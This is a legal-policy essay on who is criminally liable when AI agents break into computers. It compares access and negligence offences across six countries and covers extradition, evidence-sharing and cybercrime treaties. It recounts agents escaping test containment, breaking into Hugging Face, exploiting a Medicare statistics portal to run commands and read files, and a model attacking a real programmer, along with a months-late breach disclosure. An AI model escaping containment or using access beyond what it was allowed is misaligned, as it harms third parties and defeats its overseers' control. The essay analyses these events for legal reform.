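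Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, makes a stronger case for prosecution with *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. An appeal court upheld his conviction, so a program's independence does not protect its creator. Ballard Spahr also cites a civil case in which Porsche's remote software update damaged a customer's car system. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and only misjudged how fast it would spread. Porsche also meant its software to reach the customer's system, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its models inside the test.

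Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not look to this statute in its current form. Kiran Raj, another former senior official, called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended the hacks, and expects that it will be hard to attribute an agent's intent to its developer. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that a company may plead ignorance the first time, but can hardly do so after a second, third or fourth break-in. Repeated break-ins make carelessness easier to prove, but they do not automatically prove intent, because knowing that a model might escape differs from wanting it to escape or knowing that it is escaping now.

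The officials who would decide on charges have been cautious. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. In an executive order on 2 June, the White House had told prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. An executive order can change what prosecutors investigate first, but it cannot remove a statute's intent requirement.

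British law has much the same structure. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that defendants intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Other sections accept recklessness about impairing a computer or causing serious damage, but still require that defendants knew their own act was unauthorised. When Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer during the AI Security Institute's exercise, the testers had authorised an attack on a simulated network. They may have been careless to leave the internet open, but they do not appear to have committed an access offence unless they knew that the model was attacking an outsider and let it continue.

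In Germany, section 202a requires intent, as do the offences of altering data and sabotaging computers. Japan's Penal Code does not punish unintentional conduct unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and this rule also applies to the unauthorised access law. Chinese law punishes negligence only where a provision says so, and Article 285 of the Criminal Code, on intruding into computer systems, contains no such provision. In China, intruding into state or defence systems is a crime in itself, but intruding into an ordinary company's system is a crime only if the intruder obtains data or takes control and the case is serious. A 2011 judicial interpretation counts control of at least twenty systems as serious. Running code on 41 servers could meet that threshold, but prosecutors would still have to show that a human acted with intent.

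All these access offences therefore leave careless testing unpunished, but they differ slightly in the state of mind they require. German and Japanese courts accept conditional intent, and Chinese law treats people as acting intentionally if they know that a harmful result may follow and let it happen. A tester who thought the AI might well break into someone's servers and ran it anyway could be guilty in all three countries. An American or British court would find it harder to convict, because recklessness is not enough for these offences and the court would look for a purpose of gaining access or near certainty that access would occur.

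The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet, which is evidence of foresight. But they had also built barriers, and German law treats people who seriously trust that a harm won't happen as negligent. Above the Law makes a similar argument under the American standard, comparing the test to a crash test in which engineers deliberately remove the brakes. It argues that the test does not look criminally reckless because OpenAI "showed an affirmative intent to keep the model contained". The comparison overlooks the earlier incidents, which gave staff less reason to trust the barriers.

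For a break-in, German law also requires intent in a particular person, but some staff saw the unauthorised internet access and others handled the June alarm. The case would be much stronger if one manager had received both reports and ordered the test to continue, or had learned that an agent was inside Hugging Face and left it running. The German leather spray directors were in a similar position after their meeting of May 1981, when they knew about the injuries. Their earlier conduct was already punishable as negligence, whereas in a break-in everything before the moment of knowledge would go unpunished.

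Knowledge is clearer in the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* explains that Perplexity kept accessing Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop, and evaded technical barriers to do so. A federal judge found strong evidence that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeal court suspended the order while it considers the case. The case is civil, but prosecutors use the same statute. A company that knows what its agent is doing and helps it continue cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted independently.

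| Harm | Offence | Fault required | Possible defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Germany | Negligent killing | Lack of care against a foreseeable, avoidable death | Individuals (companies face only fines without conviction) |
| Death in Japan | Professional negligence or negligent driving causing death | Lack of care against a foreseeable, avoidable death | Individuals |
| Death in China | Negligently causing death, or the traffic accident offence | Failing to foresee the death, or wrongly trusting that it can be avoided | Individuals |
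| Death in Britain | Gross negligence manslaughter or corporate manslaughter | Gross breach of a duty of care | Individuals and companies |
| Death in the United States | Negligent homicide or manslaughter, depending on the state | Gross carelessness or recklessness | Individuals and companies |
| Break-in in Germany | Gaining access to protected data | Intent, including conditional intent | Individuals (companies face only fines without conviction) |
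| Break-in in Japan | Unauthorised computer access | Intent, including conditional intent | Individuals |
| Break-in in China | Illegally obtaining data or controlling a system | Intent, including letting the result happen | Individuals and units |
| Break-in in Britain | Unauthorised access to computer material | Intent to gain access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Individuals and companies |
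| Break-in in the United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Individuals and companies |

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared an AI developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The comparison works for negligent killing, which Gless and colleagues also used a tiger to explain. The owner could go to prison if the tiger killed a neighbour, but nobody would charge the owner with burglary if it only got into the neighbour's house. If an escaped AI agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, prosecutors in every country covered here could have investigated a negligent killing, even if the test and the carelessness had been the same as in the Hugging Face case.

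### New duties for developers

Legislators could reasonably leave careless break-ins unpunished. German criminal law does not punish people who carelessly damage someone else's property either, because the owner can sue them. The victims of an AI break-in may also have civil claims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. That law applies to people who knowingly access a computer without permission or cause such access. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

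The nonprofit also relies on a California civil law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot treat the agent as an independent third party, which is how Nezu would protect makers in Japan. But the plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI itself acted "knowingly".

Civil claims may not be enough if break-ins become frequent. A single escaped system can enter many organisations before anyone notices, whereas a careless person usually damages only a few things. Victims may also never learn which company's agent was responsible; Hugging Face did not know at first. These risks justify a legal duty to contain dangerous tests and report escapes. Whether breaking that duty should be a crime depends on how serious the carelessness is and whether fines from a regulator would work.

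One of the American bills of 2026, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". It would close the gap only if the new offence did not require operators to intend the break-in. Bailey doubts that rewriting the statute for AI would help, since such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology. A legislature could respect that principle by punishing anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers, whether or not the software is AI.

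According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require leading AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut down or slow their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. These duties fit the Hugging Face case better than an access offence does, because a court could examine whether a company had a working shutdown procedure and what its staff did after an alarm, without deciding what the model intended. But the power to order a shutdown helps only if the government learns of the danger in time, and OpenAI's own staff did not recognise it on 27 June.

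Britain has adopted a similar method for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company responsible for such a car commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. The Act punishes a human and corporate failure that prosecutors can prove from documents. China's offence for internet companies that refuse to carry out security duties, which Yu takes as a model, is narrower. It applies only after a regulator has ordered the company to correct its conduct, so it would not have covered a first break-in.

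The new duties should not make it a crime merely to switch off a model's safeguards for a test. Developers do this to find out what a criminal could do with the model, and they would learn less if they tested only the protected version. The law can instead require them to isolate such a test from the internet, monitor it and stop it if the model shows signs of escaping. It should also protect honest reporting. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own report, and companies would disclose less if they expected every admission to lead to prosecution.

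An offence of recklessly or grossly negligently failing to contain a dangerous system would close most of the gap. It would cover a company that ignored repeated alarms, even if nobody wanted a break-in. It would not cover a company whose agent escaped through an unknown flaw despite good isolation and prompt monitoring. There would be no more reason to punish that company than a car maker whose well-tested brakes failed once. The victim should still be compensated, which a fund or strict civil liability could do. Convicting the agent would not compensate the victim or fix the flaw.

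Developers' duties also do not determine what users must do. In the price-list case, the agent ran in an ordinary office, and the employee had no access to the developer's tests or alarms. The law could reasonably require an employer to limit the passwords and systems an agent can reach, and to stop using the agent after a known intrusion. An employee who only asked for a price list should not be criminally liable because the agent found an old password.

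## What the differences mean for cooperation between states

A duty to contain dangerous AI systems protects victims only if prosecutors can reach the company that breaks it. In the price-list case, the supplier's server might be in another country. In June 2026, a similar break-in involved the United States and Australia.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved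 both public and non-public data.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Like the agent in the price-list case, it worked around an obstacle during an ordinary research task.

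According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a model reached four Australian government systems in June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

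Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not published the inquiry's findings, but a likely reason for that outcome is the intent requirement that protects careless testers elsewhere.

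### What an Australian prosecutor would need

Jurisdiction, a state's power to apply its criminal law to an act and try the person responsible, would cause little trouble here. Australia's Criminal Code applies its computer offences to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia, and the Medicare server was there. The United States also has jurisdiction, because OpenAI ran the agent from there. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, known as the Budapest Convention, states with overlapping jurisdiction must consult, where appropriate, on which of them should prosecute.

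Even with jurisdiction, Australia would have to ask the United States to extradite an OpenAI manager in San Francisco who had knowingly let the agent into the portal. Extradition is the surrender of a person for trial or punishment, and it normally requires dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be an offence in both countries. The offences need not have the same name or elements. Under the Budapest Convention, it is enough that the underlying conduct is criminal in the state that receives the request.

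Australia and the United States punish much the same conduct, but their extradition treaty covers only offences that carry more than one year in prison in both countries. Australian law punishes anyone who intentionally causes access to restricted data, knowing that it is unauthorised, with up to two years in prison. American law also requires intentional access without authorisation, but the basic offence carries at most one year. It becomes more serious if, for example, the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Even a manager who knew all about a breach might therefore escape extradition if the breach was minor.

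Australia would also need evidence, almost all of which is in the United States: the agent's logs, the instructions staff gave it, and their messages about what it had done. States obtain such evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which the authorities of one country collect it for a criminal case in another. As a first step, the Budapest Convention lets a state ask another to order the quick preservation of data, normally without showing dual criminality, and every member keeps a contact point open at all hours.

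Australia and the United States also have an agreement, in force since 2024, that lets investigators in serious cases send orders directly to technology companies in the other country. But Australia may not use it to target American citizens or companies, so in a case against OpenAI it would have to seek the company's own records through the slower treaty procedure.

None of these tools works until the victim knows about the intrusion, so OpenAI's willingness to report it mattered more than any treaty. Services Australia could not have asked anyone to preserve the logs in June because it had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and offered supporting evidence when it wrote in September.

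### A German company, or an AI as the offender

Suppose the developer had been German. Germany's constitution forbids the extradition of German citizens except to EU member states and international courts, so the developer would not have to stand trial in Australia. Germany would have to consider prosecuting the developer itself. Under section 202a, prosecutors would have to prove at least conditional intent, which is slightly easier to establish than the state of mind that Australian and American law require.

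States cannot extradite companies. Australia could try the company in its own courts if it could serve the charges, and could collect a fine from any assets in Australia. Collecting a criminal fine abroad is much harder, because courts traditionally do not enforce another country's penal judgments without a treaty.

Germany's refusal to convict companies does not always prevent it from helping states that do. Its law on mutual assistance also covers foreign proceedings over conduct that Germany would punish with a regulatory fine. German authorities could therefore collect evidence for an Australian trial of a German company, though they would look for a responsible human behind the company's offence. A 2005 European Union decision goes further, requiring member states to enforce fines that other member states have imposed on companies, even if they do not accept that companies can be criminally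 liable.

Suppose instead that Australia had adopted Hallevy's direct liability model and charged the agent. Australia would still have jurisdiction, since the harm occurred on an Australian server. Extradition would fail, however, because extradition treaties provide for the surrender of persons and American law does not treat an AI as one. The dual criminality requirement would not be met either. No human intended the intrusion, so an American court would find that nobody had committed an offence under American law.

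The United States might still share evidence if Australian prosecutors also investigated the people at OpenAI, because that inquiry would concern conduct both countries recognise as potentially criminal. But Australia could not get a sentence against the model carried out there. To enforce an order to delete the model, an American court would have to destroy an American company's property because of a verdict against something that American law cannot convict. Australia could at most ban the use of the model on its own territory, which it could do by regulation without a verdict.

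### Attempts at common rules

European governments considered a treaty on these questions before AI agents were common. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, published a *Feasibility study on a future Council of Europe instrument on Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* in 2020. Its committee on crime had asked experts to define the scope and main elements of such an instrument, preferably a convention. The experts concentrated on automated driving, which made sense at the time because a car built in one country can kill someone in a second while its owner lives in a third, and because driving was the field in which machines were already replacing a human who could be at fault.

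The study has not led to a criminal law treaty. Its main example also fits the present problem badly, because all the countries in this comparison punish negligent killing in some form and would usually find dual criminality after a fatal crash. Dual criminality is harder to establish for computer break-ins, since careless ones are not access offences in any of them.

The International Association of Penal Law, a scholarly body, took up the subject for its 2024 congress in Paris. Scholars from many countries wrote national reports on how their law deals with AI, and the congress adopted resolutions that keep criminal liability with humans and companies. The resolutions do not bind any state, but they suggest that the positions of Liu Xianquan and Gaede have little support when criminal lawyers from different traditions have to agree on a text.

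The Council of Europe adopted a general convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. It obliges states to ensure accountability for harm to human rights and to manage risks, but it creates no offences. It also mostly excludes systems still in research, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an internal agent that breaks into a health agency, but only if testing such an agent was likely to threaten those values, and a break-in at a portal of health spending statistics is a weak example of such a threat.

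The two cybercrime conventions are the most relevant to the break-ins. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, states must make companies liable if a person in a leading position commits a cybercrime for the company's benefit. They must also do so if poor supervision by such a person allowed someone under the company's authority to commit one. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, so Germany can comply without convicting companies.

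The convention's rule on poor supervision nearly covers AI agents, but it applies only if the subordinate who commits the offence is a "natural person", meaning a human being. If a company replaces the employee with an agent, the convention no longer obliges states to hold the company liable, however bad the supervision was. States could close this gap by adding automated systems to the rule. They would not have to call the system an offender, because the fault would lie in the supervision.

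Article 18 of the United Nations cybercrime convention, adopted in December 2024, requires states to make companies liable for participating in the offences the convention covers. This liability can again be criminal, civil or administrative. The article does not mention a natural person, which leaves more room for new forms of company liability, but the access offence still has to be intentional.

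The UN cybercrime convention matters mainly because of which states might join. The United States, Germany, Japan, Britain and Australia belong to the Budapest Convention, and China does not. China signed the UN convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign then. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's server, or a Chinese agent into an American company's, investigators would have to rely on the mutual assistance agreement the two countries signed in 2000 and on political goodwill.

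In November 2026, according to a Prime Minister's Office announcement, Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this.

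Statements about human control fit better with holding humans liable than with prosecuting AI, since a government that promises human control accepts that some human should answer when that control fails. But they do not specify whom a court should convict. The compact's disclosure plan is more concrete, and an agreed deadline for telling a foreign government about a breach would have shortened the 83 days.

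### Disputes in journals and differences in law

The dispute over whether a machine can be culpable fills most of the literature but has not yet obstructed a single request for assistance, because no state here lets its courts convict an AI. Other differences already affect cooperation, or soon may:

| Difference | Status | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI can be culpable | Scholars disagree, the law in force does not | None unless a state changes its law |
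| Whether companies are convicts or only pay fines | Law in force | Small, since the conventions accept either |
| Whether accepting the risk of a break-in counts as intent | Law in force | Could defeat an extradition request in a borderline case |
| Whether a state surrenders its own citizens | Law in force | Large for Germany and China, which refuse (Germany with exceptions), and small for the United States and Britain, which do not |
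| Whether a company must prevent harm by its AI on pain of a criminal penalty | Under discussion in Australia | Large if only some states adopt it |

The third difference could lead an American court to refuse a German request to extradite a tester who accepted that an agent might escape. Japan generally does not extradite its own citizens unless a treaty provides otherwise.

### Who can be guilty, or what companies must do

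Arguably, states must first agree on who can be guilty, because a conviction has to make sense to the state that helps enforce it. A German case provides some evidence for this. In December 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the extradition to Italy of an American citizen whom an Italian court had sentenced in his absence to thirty years in prison. It reasoned that, under the culpability principle, a court must be able to establish personal guilt properly. A German court might similarly object to surrendering a developer for an offence that requires no fault, such as those Krook proposes.

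The record on companies suggests that states can cooperate despite such differences. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials requires countries that do not convict companies to impose effective non-criminal penalties instead. American and German authorities worked together to investigate worldwide bribery by the engineering company Siemens. In 2008, Siemens pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a regulatory fine in Munich on the same day. Prosecutors did not have to settle whether a company can be guilty before they shared evidence.

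But the Siemens case involved employees who paid bribes on purpose, and both countries punished that conduct. In the Medicare case, no offence covers the conduct. States therefore need to agree on less than the first view requires, but on more than reporting and evidence. They can disagree about machines and even about the nature of corporate guilt, as long as each makes serious failure to contain an AI system an offence. The conduct of the people and companies would then satisfy dual criminality.

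Australia's review points in this direction. The government accepted its 18 recommendations, one of which is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Like Slabe's proposal, the offence would concern the company's precautions. Another option is a criminal penalty for egregious breaches of the new safety rules. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

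If Australia acts alone, though, the offence will work mainly against companies with a presence or assets there. An American executive whose company neglected its precautions would have committed an offence in Australia but perhaps not in the United States, so an extradition request would probably fail.

Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* quotes two legal academics on the choice of penalties. Michael Duffy welcomes both criminal and civil liability but expects that fault and the foreseeability of harm will be hard to prove. Ed Santow thinks civil penalties will be much more useful. He compares the idea with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct draws a civil penalty and reckless disregard can lead to criminal charges. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disagrees, arguing that it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies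 enough.

A drawback of civil penalties is that regulators may not be able to use mutual legal assistance treaties to get logs from abroad, because those treaties generally serve criminal investigations. Regulators would instead have to make cooperation a condition of doing business in their country. Australia's planned rules would partly do this by requiring developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents.

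The Australian review suggests protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses, with limits like the existing ones on how agencies may use information from hacked organisations. An Australian promise would not bind an American prosecutor who later obtained the report, so a company facing investigation in several countries might say as little as possible in all of them. The Budapest Convention already lets a state hand over evidence on condition that the recipient uses it only for the case in the request. A reporting agreement could set a similar condition, for example by barring every participating state from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that made it, while leaving prosecutors free to prove the facts from other sources.

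### Could a state shelter its developers?

Scholars in all the traditions compared here worry that companies would use an AI's guilt to avoid liability themselves. The related worry between states is that a government eager for AI investment could allow AI systems to be prosecuted, convict a program, and declare the matter closed.

Convicting the agent would protect its developer less than this suggests. The rule against trying someone twice applies only to the person who stood trial. If a court in one country convicted the agent, the country where the server was could still prosecute the developer, who would not have stood trial. An employee of the company would then risk arrest when travelling to that country, or to a third country willing to extradite.

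A greater danger is that making AI a defendant often comes with a rule that the machine's free act breaks the link between the developer and the harm. Nezu, who proposes such a rule for Japan, would still punish provable mistakes, but a less careful legislature could excuse the developer entirely. The developer's conduct would then not be an offence at home, so the dual criminality requirement would not be met and the government could lawfully refuse extradition. It might also refuse to hand over evidence. Such refusals would set back cooperation over fatal crashes, which most states can now prosecute as negligence.

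A state can already shelter careless developers from prosecution for break-ins by their AI systems, without recognising AI defendants, if it keeps the intent requirement and refuses to surrender its citizens, as Germany and China do for reasons unrelated to AI. A company could also move its riskiest tests to a country with no containment rules, as firms move profits to low-tax countries. Bans on AI personhood like Utah's don't address either problem, so states that worry about havens would do better to press for common duties on testing.

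A treaty could deal with the other danger with a single clause. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention provides that a company's liability does not affect the criminal liability of the people who committed the offence. A similar clause for AI would oblige states to judge developers, operators and users by their own conduct, whatever status national law gives the system. Scholars such as Liu Xianquan and Hu, who think a machine could be culpable, could accept it because they would also prosecute people alongside the machine, but Nezu would have to give up part of his proposal.
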